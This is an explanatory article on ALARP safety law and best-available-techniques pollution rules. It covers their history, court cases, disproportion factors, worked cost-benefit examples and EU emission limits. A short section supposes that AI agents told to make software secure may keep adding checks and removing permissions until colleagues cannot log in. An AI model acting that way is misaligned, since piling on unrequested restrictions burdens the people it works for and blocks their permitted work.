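# ALARP and best-available-technology rules: two answers to how far to reduce risk

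## When to stop reducing a risk

ALARP and BAT rules are two legal standards for how far to reduce a risk. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British and offshore safety law. It requires the person or firm that creates a risk to keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. BAT stands for "best available techniques" in the European Union and Britain, and "best available technology" in the United States. It is used mostly in environmental law and requires a firm to perform as well as the best methods its industry can practically use, regardless of the harm at its own site.

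Both standards exist because the instruction "make it safe" doesn't specify when to stop. An owner can nearly always reduce a risk further, for example by adding a second alarm to a tank or having a guard check a gate every half hour instead of every hour, but each further reduction usually costs more than the last. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells new staff in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that the only way to eliminate the risk from an activity is to stop the activity, and that some harm will occur even where everyone has done what the law requires.

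### The rising price of safety

HSE defines a risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. Water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk is the chance that somebody slips on it, together with how badly they are likely to be hurt. When both are numbers, analysts often multiply them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising its own proposals, gives the general method, which is to list the values an outcome might take, multiply each by its probability, and add up the results.

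Multiplying probability by the number of deaths can give the same figure for risks that few people would regard as the same. A one-in-ten chance of a single death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. HM Treasury tells officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes separately, because the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture them.

Suppose a tank at a small factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that would kill two people, or 0.002 expected deaths a year. The owner could buy three protective measures, each of which would halve the remaining risk.

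| Measure, in order of purchase | Cost per year | Yearly chance of failure afterwards | Expected deaths avoided per year | Cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | £500 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 | £500,000 |
| Automatic shut-off valve | £1,500 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.0005 | £3 million |
| Backup valve | £6,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.00025 | £24 million |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is common. The cost of the next step, which economists call the marginal cost, rises here for two reasons. A sensible owner buys the cheapest protection first, and each later purchase has less risk left to reduce. Like the alarm, the backup valve halves the remaining risk, but it costs 48 times as much per death avoided.

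### Putting money on both sides

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard tool for deciding whether such a step is worth taking. The analyst puts all the costs and benefits of a measure into a common unit, usually money, and compares them. The ordinary rule, as HSE describes it, is to adopt a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. For the tank, the analyst must therefore put a price on an expected death avoided.

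British officials use a figure called the value of preventing a fatality, or VPF, which measures what society would pay for a small change in the risk of death. The name misleads people, and HM Treasury states that "VPF is not the value of a life." Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly risk of dying by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, one fewer of them will die, though nobody can identify who was saved. If each person would pay £20 for that reduction, together they would pay £2 million, which is the value of preventing one fatality. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) defines VPF in much the same terms.

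The Department for Transport publishes the current official figure in its *TAG data book*, which it revises from time to time. In 2002 the figure was £1.14 million in 2000 prices for both road and rail deaths, according to a minister's written answer of 24 July 2002 in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Officials raise the figure as real incomes grow, as HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis explain, and prices have also risen, so today's figure is much higher. For the tank, a round figure of £2 million is adequate.

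At that value, the alarm brings £2,000 of benefit a year for £500, the shut-off valve £1,000 for £1,500, and the backup valve £500 for £6,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore justifies buying only the alarm.

That verdict is sensitive to the inputs. If the tank's true chance of failure is one in 500, every benefit doubles and the shut-off valve passes. The verdict on the valve changes at about one in 670, which HM Treasury would call its switching value, and few factory owners know a tank's failure rate that precisely. HSE wants duty-holders to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when they use the analysis to argue that they don't need to do more.

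Analysts also discount later costs and benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. The Treasury's rate is 3.5% a year, but HSE uses an effective rate of about 1.5% for health and safety benefits because the value of preventing a fatality grows with incomes. The choice of rate alone can decide whether a long-lived safety measure passes or fails, since preventing £1,000 of harm twenty years from now counts as roughly £740 today at 1.5% and £500 at 3.5%.

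The price put on a death is also partly a convention. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport consultancy TRL, examines human costs and lost output, which make up more than two-thirds of the official cost of road injuries. It concludes that the method for calculating lost output ignores how earnings rise over a working life, and so undervalues the young people who make up most of the casualties. Health officials use a related measure, the price of one extra year of life in full health, for which the Regulatory Policy Committee points to two official figures. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000, while the health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policy.

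HM Treasury defends putting a number on human safety by arguing that an appraisal without one would in effect treat safety as worth nothing. That seems right as far as it goes, but the Treasury also describes the figure as an average over representative samples of the population and rules out using it for emergencies and rescues. The figure is used to choose between levels of protection in advance.

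### Four places to stop

The tank's owner could stop at any of four points. The simplest rule is a fixed limit. If the law allows a failure chance of one in 3,000 a year, the owner stops after fitting the shut-off valve, which lowers the chance to one in 4,000. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner stops sooner, after the alarm, because each later measure costs more than it is worth.

ALARP goes past that point. It would quite likely require the shut-off valve, which costs one and a half times its benefit, but the backup valve, at twelve times, is much harder to insist on. Under a BAT rule, the costs and benefits for this particular tank hardly matter. If the best-run factories routinely fit backup valves, this factory must do the same.

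These stopping points differ in how much they let the duty-holder decide. A prescriptive rule specifies the method, such as fitting a guard of a given height to a particular machine. Under a goal-setting duty, the duty-holder chooses how to achieve a required result.

British safety law was once heavily prescriptive. A committee under Lord Robens, whose report led to the present system, counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, according to *Reflections on Robens* (History of Occupational Safety and Health). A new regulation under the factory and office laws took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen, too slow to keep up with changes in machinery. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* instead centred on general duties, most of them qualified by "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning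 the same as ALARP.

The move from prescriptive rules to goals made compliance harder to judge. Under a prescriptive rule, a firm knows beforehand whether it complies, and an inspector can check with a tape measure. Under a goal, HSE admits, both sides have to exercise judgement, and it can be hard to decide whether a risk is low enough. BAT rules fall somewhere in between. They require a level of performance, but that level is based on methods firms already use.

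### The alkali works

People were already arguing about some of this in the 1860s, over the fumes from soda factories. These factories, called alkali works, made soda from common salt and gave off hydrogen chloride, an acid gas. By the 1850s they released about 115,000 tons of it a year, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. People who sued mostly lost, because they could rarely show which works had done the damage, or even that acid gas had caused it. Parliament took an interest once wealthy landowners found their woods dying and their land losing value.

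In 1862 a House of Lords committee heard from William Gossage, a manufacturer whose tower, invented in 1836, could condense acid gas almost completely. The Alkali Act of 1863 then required every works to condense 95% of its acid gas. Parliament could set this fixed limit with some confidence because the technology already existed. Richard Hawes, who studied the pollution at St Helens in Lancashire, notes that historians have credited the early Acts' success to a cheap, simple condenser and to the conciliatory manner of the first inspector, the chemist Robert Angus Smith.

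Manufacturers had no equivalent of the Gossage tower for other fumes. For many of these, they had no technical means of reducing emissions to a desirable level, as the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation* explains. A numerical limit would therefore have been either impossible to meet or too loose to matter. Smith and his colleague Alfred Fletcher wanted manufacturers to use the "best practicable means" at any given time and adopt better ones as they appeared, rather than wait for a perfect solution. A Royal Commission took up the idea in 1876, and Parliament wrote it into the Alkali Act of 1881 with manufacturers' support.

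The new duty applied alongside the old limit. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* required owners to condense their acid gas to a set standard and also to use the best practicable means to prevent the escape of other noxious gases.

Inspectors enforced the duty gently. According to *Alkali Manufactories*, an article from the time reprinted by HackerNoon, they visited 1,057 works in 1888 and took legal action against two firms, one of which paid a £20 fine for failing to use the best practicable means. One manufacturer thought government inspection benefited the owners of chemical works. But this record could also mean that the inspectors demanded little.

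"Best practicable means" contains the main ideas behind both modern rules. "Best" refers to the leading methods in the trade, and "practicable" to what an owner can reasonably bear. Best-available-technology rules for pollution descend directly from this standard. Its link to ALARP, the safety rule, is looser because the courts worked out the meaning of "reasonably practicable" separately, most famously in a 1949 coal-mining case.

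For a while, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* contained both ideas. Alongside the Act's general safety duties, section 5 required firms to use the "best practicable means" against harmful emissions. This duty covered how a firm ran and supervised its plant as well as the equipment itself. The Environmental Protection Act 1990 then moved industrial emissions into a separate permit system, and the old duty lapsed in England and Wales in December 1996.

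After that, safety law continued to weigh cost against risk in each workplace, while pollution law came to compare each firm with the best in its industry. One reason may be the trouble that the alkali works' neighbours had in court. Fumes from several chimneys mix, which makes it hard to prove whose gas killed which tree, and a rule about methods removes the need for that proof. The risk from a factory tank is easier to estimate and to weigh against the cost of a valve, because the tank threatens particular people in a known place.

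### An open-ended instruction

AI agents have brought the question into software. These programs use language models to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a command line. People give them instructions like "make this secure", much as an owner might tell an engineer to make a tank safe. Security work also becomes more burdensome the further it goes. An agent can always add another check on user input or remove another permission. The person who gave the instruction then has higher computing bills and slower software, and sometimes colleagues who can no longer log in.

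A human contractor usually stops when the budget runs out, or calls the client to ask. An AI agent does not get tired, and an extra hour of its work may cost very little, so it may keep working after a contractor would have stopped. It may also stop far too early, after the first repair that looks adequate. An instruction like "Make this secure" gives no numerical target or list of approved methods, and there is usually no inspector to ask how much is enough.

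## ALARP: reduce risk until the cost is grossly out of proportion

### The fall at Marine Colliery

The 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board* arose from the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales. He was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had a hidden flaw called a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the rock beside it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable.

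The owner was the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. It argued that there had been no sign of the flaw, and that propping every road in every mine in case one hid a similar flaw would be an impossible burden. The claimant's lawyers answered that expense was no excuse. As Gilles recounts in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (2002), they wanted to limit the exception to unforeseen accidents and interference by unauthorised people, and to deny it to an owner who had left the walls unsupported to save money.

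The Court of Appeal let the owner take expense into account. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside it. The owner must do this weighing before any accident happens and must prove the disproportion.

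The Board lost because its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the English legal-advice body CASCAIDr. The court therefore never had to decide how large a disproportion between cost and risk would count as gross.

Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham Co.* (1954), the House of Lords ruled for a mine owner that could show the weighing of risk against cost. A roof fall had killed a gypsum miner, again because of a flaw that nobody could have detected. No such fall had happened in that mine for 20 years. Lord Reid, quoted by Gilles, reasoned that the danger was very rare and that props would have been costly and troublesome, though not prohibitively so, would not have given complete protection, and would have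 given the men a false sense of security. The company started using props near the spot after the accident, but the Lords did not take this as proof that it should have used them before.

Judges had been weighing risk against the trouble of preventing it for some time. In a 1938 case, an engineer had taken the guard off a machine for a few minutes to repair and test it, and a passing worker put his hand in the moving parts. Lord Atkin thought the exposure so short that any other protection would have been disproportionate. The trial judge had thought the opposite, because a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. Weighing risk against trouble doesn't settle whether a judge should first consider how small the risk was or how easy the remedy was. Lord Atkin wrote "disproportionate" without "grossly", and lawyers still argue over how much the extra word adds.

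### The 1974 Act and the challenge from Brussels

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase from mining to work in general. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business puts at risk. Breaching either duty is a crime, even if nobody is harmed. Exposing people to a foreseeable risk is enough, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, explains in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

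Some British safety duties are absolute. Others require what is "practicable", and in 1974 Lord Diplock read one of these as demanding every physically practicable step, however great the cost. "Reasonably practicable" is the mildest of the three standards, but Parliament made it stricter by reversing the burden of proof, which normally falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial. Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has shown that the employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer who, like the Coal Board, has no evidence that anybody considered the question will find it hard to prove this.

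The European Commission nevertheless thought the British wording was too soft. A 1989 directive required employers to keep workers safe and healthy in every aspect of their work, without the phrase "reasonably practicable". Its preamble stated that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. Britain and Ireland had asked for the phrase during the negotiations, but the other governments had refused. The Commission first complained in 1997 and sued Britain in 2005.

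In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission argued that an employer must answer for any harm at work, with a narrow exception for abnormal or exceptional events. Britain replied that its law already made employers automatically liable, subject to one narrowly defined defence, and that courts applied the defence without regard to the employer's finances. It added that criminal penalties deter better than damages, because employers can insure against damages, and that Britain had long had one of the lowest rates of workplace accidents in the Union. The low accident rate is weak evidence for the wording of its law, since accident rates also depend on the kinds of work people do in each country.

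The court dismissed the action in June 2007. It found that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not explained what else the employer's supposedly absolute duty contained. The Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any precaution. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a news release issued the same day, announced that the court had upheld the phrase. The judgment was a little narrower, because the court held that the Commission had failed to prove its case but did not endorse the British test as the best reading of the directive.

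### Three bands of risk

HSE sorts risks by size first, because an employer with a thousand hazards can't weigh each of them as a court would. The framework for doing this grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the resulting framework to hazards of all kinds.

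| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

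These are risks to an individual. The tank in the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a failure that would kill two people. If both are workers who are always beside it, each one's risk is at the top of the tolerable band, and the alarm and valves reduce it. If they are neighbours in the house next door, the risk to each is ten times the limit. Even with the alarm and both valves, the risk would be one in 8,000, which is still unacceptable, and the owner would have to find another safeguard or move the tank.

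Most employers never come near the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". HSE set them with the hardest-to-control activities in mind. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, drawn from a study of the refineries and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

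The bands are policy, and the Act contains no such numbers. Regulators use them mainly to decide where to spend their time. ONR stresses that the legal duty applies whatever the size of the risk. An operator might have done everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant that poses an unacceptable risk. A firm might also break the law by leaving a risk of one in two million that a £10 bracket would remove, though in practice an inspector is unlikely to raise a risk in the lowest band.

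### Good practice first

For most hazards, the employer does no calculation. Instead, the employer first finds out what competent people already do about the hazard and does the same. HSE calls this relevant good practice, which its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of case.

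Approved Codes of Practice have the most authority. A firm on trial that has not followed one will lose unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. Regulators' guidance ranks next, followed by British and international standards and trade bodies' guidance, and then by unwritten practices shared across an industry. HSE forms its view by consulting employers, unions, suppliers and others, so someone has usually already compared cost and risk for a typical workplace.

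The plainest difference between ALARP and a BAT rule is that good practice under ALARP only has to be good enough. ONR tells its inspectors that best practice goes beyond what the law requires and that they should not normally consider it. HSE warns its staff against enforcing a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. A firm that has gone further than the law requires may later drop back to what it requires.

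Good practice is stricter than case-by-case weighing when the danger is brief. Lord Atkin excused the unguarded machine because the danger lasted only minutes, but if good practice calls for a guard on moving parts, HSE expects one however briefly the machine runs.

New plant must meet current good practice. For old plant, the owner compares it with the current standard and makes whatever upgrades are reasonably practicable, which may mean a partial upgrade or a different measure. An owner may depart from good practice, but must satisfy HSE that the alternative is at least as safe. The courts make the final decision, since relevant good practice has no legal force of its own.

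### One more measure

Good practice may not be enough where an accident could kill many people, or where the technology is too new to have established good practice. The duty-holder must then look for further measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, reduced this stage to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must list the further measures available, and there will rarely be none. The only acceptable reason for leaving a listed measure undone is gross disproportion.

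Often common sense is enough. A cheap measure that removes a large risk goes in, and an expensive one that barely changes anything stays out. For the cases in between, the duty-holder can set out the comparison in money. A measure is required unless

cost > disproportion factor × benefit,

where the benefit is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm that the accident would do. With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A higher factor tilts the decision towards safety.

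The usual figures come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. By these figures, the tank's shut-off valve is required whoever is at risk, because it costs one and a half times its benefit. The backup valve is not required, because it costs twelve times its benefit, which is above the highest factor.

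These suggestions are not law. HSE endorses no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. Its nuclear inspectors used Locke's numbers as a starting point, and its chemical inspectors used something similar. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed that the factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk, mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, and acknowledged that it was "still unclear" how the factor rises in between. In the unacceptable band the factor does not apply, because the operator must act almost regardless of cost.

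Regulators also set rules for counting costs and benefits. ONR lets a firm count lost profit as a cost, but if the work lengthens a shutdown that would have happened anyway, the firm may count only the extra days. Whether the firm can afford the measure is irrelevant. If a measure protects one group by moving the danger to another, HSE tells inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* to subtract the added risk from the benefit. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason not to follow established good practice.

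### HSE's explosion

The checklist that HSE inspectors use to review such analyses includes a worked example of how much a chemical plant's owner should be ready to spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion. The plant has 25 years of operation left and a one-in-100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others.

Over 25 years, the chance of an explosion is 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000. For each group, HSE multiplies the number of people by the then official value of preventing that harm, and then by the chance of an explosion.

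| Harm | People | Value of preventing each case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10 because the consequences are so severe, and it considers a higher factor unlikely. The owner might therefore reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. An owner who wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

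£93,000 may seem a small sum for preventing 20 deaths, but it is small because the explosion is so unlikely, and it depends on the estimate of one in 100,000. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the ceiling rises to £930,000. No plant can check such an estimate against its own history. The example also leaves out discounting and counts only deaths and injuries as harm. A real analysis would also count the cost of evacuating the neighbours, and would subtract the owner's savings, such as avoided damage to the plant, from the cost of the measure.

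The example may be inconsistent with another that HSE uses to show new staff what gross disproportion means. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously too much, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is "obviously proportionate". It gives no probability for the explosion. Under the checklist's method, with the same 25 years and factor of 10, spending £1 million to prevent 150 deaths is justified only if the yearly chance of the explosion is about one in 50,000 or more. At one in 100,000, the limit is about £500,000. Either HSE is assuming a likelier explosion, or it is willing to require more spending to prevent mass deaths than its own method justifies.

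### Piper Alpha

ALARP's best-known test came with the Piper Alpha disaster. On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. The fires that followed, fed by gas from pipelines connected to other platforms, destroyed the installation and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

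The 1974 Act's general duties had applied offshore since 1977, so the operator already had to do what was reasonably practicable. But the law had no way to make the operator show, before an accident, that it had done so. Detailed regulations covered particular items of equipment, and inspectors checked those. Cullen's report of 1990 recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified the major hazards and controlled the risks. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw the industry's production, to a specialist division of HSE.

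The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, and the versions that replaced them in 2005 and 2015, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The rule enforces Lord Justice Asquith's point about timing. An offshore operator must weigh the risks against the cost of reducing them before starting production, whereas the Coal Board could put this off until a man died.

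Other countries have similar regimes. Australia adopted offshore safety cases in the 1990s, drawing on Cullen's report, and operators must show that they have reduced risks to ALARP. In Ireland, the Commission for Energy Regulation published ALARP guidance under a 2010 petroleum safety law, with an appendix on the disproportion factor. Norway had begun shifting responsibility to operators before Piper Alpha, after the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people. Norwegian rules require operators to choose the solutions that give the best results unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is close to the British test, though the emphasis on "best results" resembles BAT.

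### Why its defenders prefer it

The first argument for ALARP is that it makes firms spend more and analyse more where the risk is greater. A uniform rule strict enough for a refinery beside a housing estate would ruin a village garage, and one that suits the garage would be reckless at the refinery. Under ALARP, the garage need only follow its trade's ordinary guidance, while the refinery must look for further measures, analyse them in depth and pay for them even when they cost well above their estimated benefit.

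ALARP also draws on what the duty-holder knows. An inspector visits a site for a few days a year, while the people who run it know which valve sticks and which alarm everybody ignores. A prescriptive rule makes no use of that knowledge, but under ALARP the firm must use it to list what more it could do and defend each omission. The firm may also meet the goal by a method nobody has written down yet. HSE regards this as a great advantage of the approach because it leaves room for innovation.

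ALARP keeps responsibility with whoever creates the risk. A firm that has followed a list of rules can say after an accident that the rules were deficient and blame the people who wrote them. That defence is not enough under ALARP, because meeting good practice does not always satisfy the law and the firm has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The firm chose to run the risk and holds the records, which helps justify reversing the burden of proof, though the reversal looks harsh in a criminal statute. It also gives firms a reason to keep those records.

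ALARP can require more of owners as technology improves. Suppose the price of the tank's backup valve falls from £6,000 a year to £1,000. The valve now costs twice its benefit instead of twelve times, and an owner who could properly refuse it last year may have to fit it, even though the regulations haven't changed. The alkali inspectors had hoped that "best practicable means" would tighten in the same way. ALARP can also require less, at least on paper. If evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people had believed, HSE tells its staff to accept weaker controls. Critics of nuclear regulation doubt that this happens much.

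Giving extra weight to safety is harder to defend on purely economic grounds, since a factor of 3 means paying £3 to avoid £1 of harm. But the firm pays for the measure, while its workers and neighbours bear most of the risk and have seldom had a say in it. The firm also supplies most of the estimates, and firms that stand to save money are often inclined to overstate their costs and understate the danger. If so, giving extra weight to safety may produce a more accurate result than weighing the firm's figures equally. The strength of this defence depends on how large the firm's errors are.

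### Guidance under review

HSE is revising its guidance on these steps, most of which is more than twenty years old. HSE (2025) announced a review of the ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003. The old versions are in the National Archives, and the notice, last updated on 30 June 2025, gives no date for new ones. HSE is also turning the tolerability framework into web pages but does not intend to change its principles. It has since marked its guidance for chemical sites as withdrawn, including the pair of questions and the discussion of how the disproportion factor rises.

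The duty is unaffected, because it rests on the 1974 Act and on *Edwards*. Other bodies have meanwhile updated their guidance. ONR reissued its guide in October 2025 with Locke's factors and a version of the two questions, and does not plan to review it until 2029. In January, Britain's onshore pipeline operators published a second edition of their manual, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), with an updated value of preventing a fatality and revised worked examples.

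## Best available techniques: match the best the industry can do

ALARP depends on an estimate of the risk, and for air and water pollution that estimate is often poor. BAT rules start from how well other plants in the same industry already perform, which is easier to establish. A coal-fired power station in the European Union, for example, must limit its nitrogen oxide emissions to a level that comparable stations reach with good equipment.

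### "Best", "available" and "techniques"

The main European BAT rule is the Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010), which covers sites including power stations, refineries, steelworks, chemical plants and large pig and poultry farms. National authorities must include emission limits in each site's permit and base them on best available techniques. The directive defines "best", "available" and "techniques" separately.

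"Techniques" means both the technology and the way the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and dismantles the installation. Two power stations with the same catalyst for removing nitrogen oxides may emit quite different amounts if one replaces the catalyst on time and the other lets it wear out.

Most of the limits on the duty come from the word "available". A technique is available only if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it, under economically and technically viable conditions, "taking into consideration the costs and advantages". The operator must also have reasonable access to it. A laboratory prototype therefore doesn't count. An annex to the European Union's directive lists the criteria for choosing techniques, including whether operators have successfully tried comparable methods on an industrial scale. The technique need not be in use in the operator's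 own country, so an industry can't keep the standard low just by refusing to buy technology that works abroad.

Cost first becomes relevant here, and it is judged for the industry as a whole. A technique counts as available only if most steelworks could afford it, and it then counts as available even to a steelworks that is losing money.

"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for "the environment as a whole". The last phrase matters because reducing one kind of pollution often increases another. A scrubber that sprays flue gas with limestone slurry removes sulphur dioxide, but it uses electricity and produces waste water. These cross-media effects, as regulators call them, may justify choosing a technique that doesn't have the lowest emissions of any one pollutant.

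Under this rule, the authority sets a limit that good techniques can meet. The operator may meet it in some other way and, despite the rule's name, does not have to install a particular machine.

### How Europe set a limit for coal

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets out how officials arrive at such a number. For each industry, a technical working group of national officials, industry and environmental organisations compares plants and helps produce a reference document, or BREF, describing the techniques in use and what they achieve. People call the procedure the Seville process because a Commission office in Seville runs the group.

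The review of the standard for large combustion plants began with a meeting in Seville in October 2011. *Reviewing the Large Combustion Plant BREF*, by the Swedish environmental organisation AirClim, reports that the review group was unusually large, with nearly 140 members, and that they had proposed nearly 2,400 changes to the 2006 document.

Data collection came next. Frolka (2016), in a presentation for the Czech power company ČEZ, counted 580 plant questionnaires from 2012, eight of them for Czech plants. The Seville office used the answers to write a first draft, issued in June 2013, which drew 8,500 comments. The Czechs led a campaign for the standard to take account of the fuels each country burns, and seven other governments and two industry associations backed it. Such arguments are technical, since lignite from one mine burns differently from hard coal from another, but a great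 deal of money depends on them.

The group held its final meeting in June 2015. *State of Progress of the Revision of the LCP BREF* (Bartaire, 2015) described the meeting as both technical and political. Members registered around 50 "split views", or formal dissents from the group's conclusions. Bartaire, who co-chaired an international task force on the economics of pollution control, also noted "No cost consideration." If that is right, the group neglected the part of the definition of "available" that concerns cost. But its members may have reasoned that a technique already running at many commercial plants must be affordable. In *Science at the heart of EU Policy*, the Seville office, now called the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions, describes its work as more harmonious, a process that makes consensus possible based on technical and economic data.

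Industry and environmental groups take part in the technical work and in a forum that gives an opinion on the draft, but they have no vote on the final step. According to a diagram by Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, a committee of member states decides on the "BAT conclusions", the part of the document that binds permit writers, and the Commission then publishes them as a legal decision.

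*Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Large Combustion Plants* (Pinasseau, Jankov and colleagues, 2017) is the finished reference document, and the binding conclusions appeared in August 2017. The review had taken almost six years, while the Commission's guidance expects a review with one draft to take 24 to 29 months. Poland then challenged the vote, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had applied the wrong majority rule. The Commission adopted the limits again that November.

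The conclusions give a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas, as a yearly average, for a large existing boiler that burns pulverised hard coal. The directive contains an older, looser limit of 200 for such plants. The conclusions use a range because the same technique performs differently in different boilers. The top of the range is binding, so the plant may not exceed 150 in normal operation. Eurelectric's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive & Targeted Stakeholder Survey* (2024) notes that authorities had four years from publication to review permits and bring them into line. A plant could therefore still lawfully run on its old permit ten years after the review began.

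### When the cost is disproportionate

Authorities consider cost again at the individual site. An authority may allow emissions above the range if the cost of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefits. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. A lack of room for a catalyst in the boiler house might therefore justify an exception, but the owner's heavy debts can't.

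In an invented example, a coal plant emits 190 milligrams and would have to fit a catalyst to reach 150. The catalyst would keep 500 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year out of the air. If officials value the damage at €10,000 a tonne, the benefit is €5 million a year. If the catalyst costs €4 million a year, the owner has no case for an exception. If it costs €40 million a year because the builders would have to move half the plant to make room, the owner probably has one. At €8 million the answer is unclear, because the directive doesn't state how large a disproportion has to be. ALARP doesn't state this either, but British safety regulators have at least suggested factors.

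Even a successful owner gets limited relief. The authority can't go above the directive's ceiling of 200, and it must publish its reasons.

National regulators found these decisions hard. *Experience of Derogations from IED BAT-AEL's*, by IMPEL, a network of European environmental authorities, reports trouble with cost-benefit analysis and with defining "disproportionate". In a survey by the consultancy AMEC, five member states said they had a standard method for calculating the benefits, but there was little information on how anyone tested for disproportion. In England, the Environment Agency offers applicants a calculator, the *IED derogation cost-benefit analysis tool*, which uses official damage costs for air pollution.

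The exception brings BAT closer to ALARP, since both require an owner who wants to do less to justify it. But an ALARP duty-holder at any site may argue for doing less because the risk is small. Under the European rule, the authority first requires the industry's standard and considers local benefits only if something unusual about the site makes compliance expensive.

### The 2024 revision

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changed how authorities choose a limit within the range. Many had been choosing the laxest figure, which for the coal boiler would be 150. According to the directive's preamble, this weakened protection and discouraged the firms that were ahead of the rest. An authority must now set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve with best available techniques. The operator has to analyse whether the plant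 could meet the strict end of the range, and gets a looser limit only if it shows that the plant can't. If the coal boiler could reach 90 but not 65, its limit would be 90.

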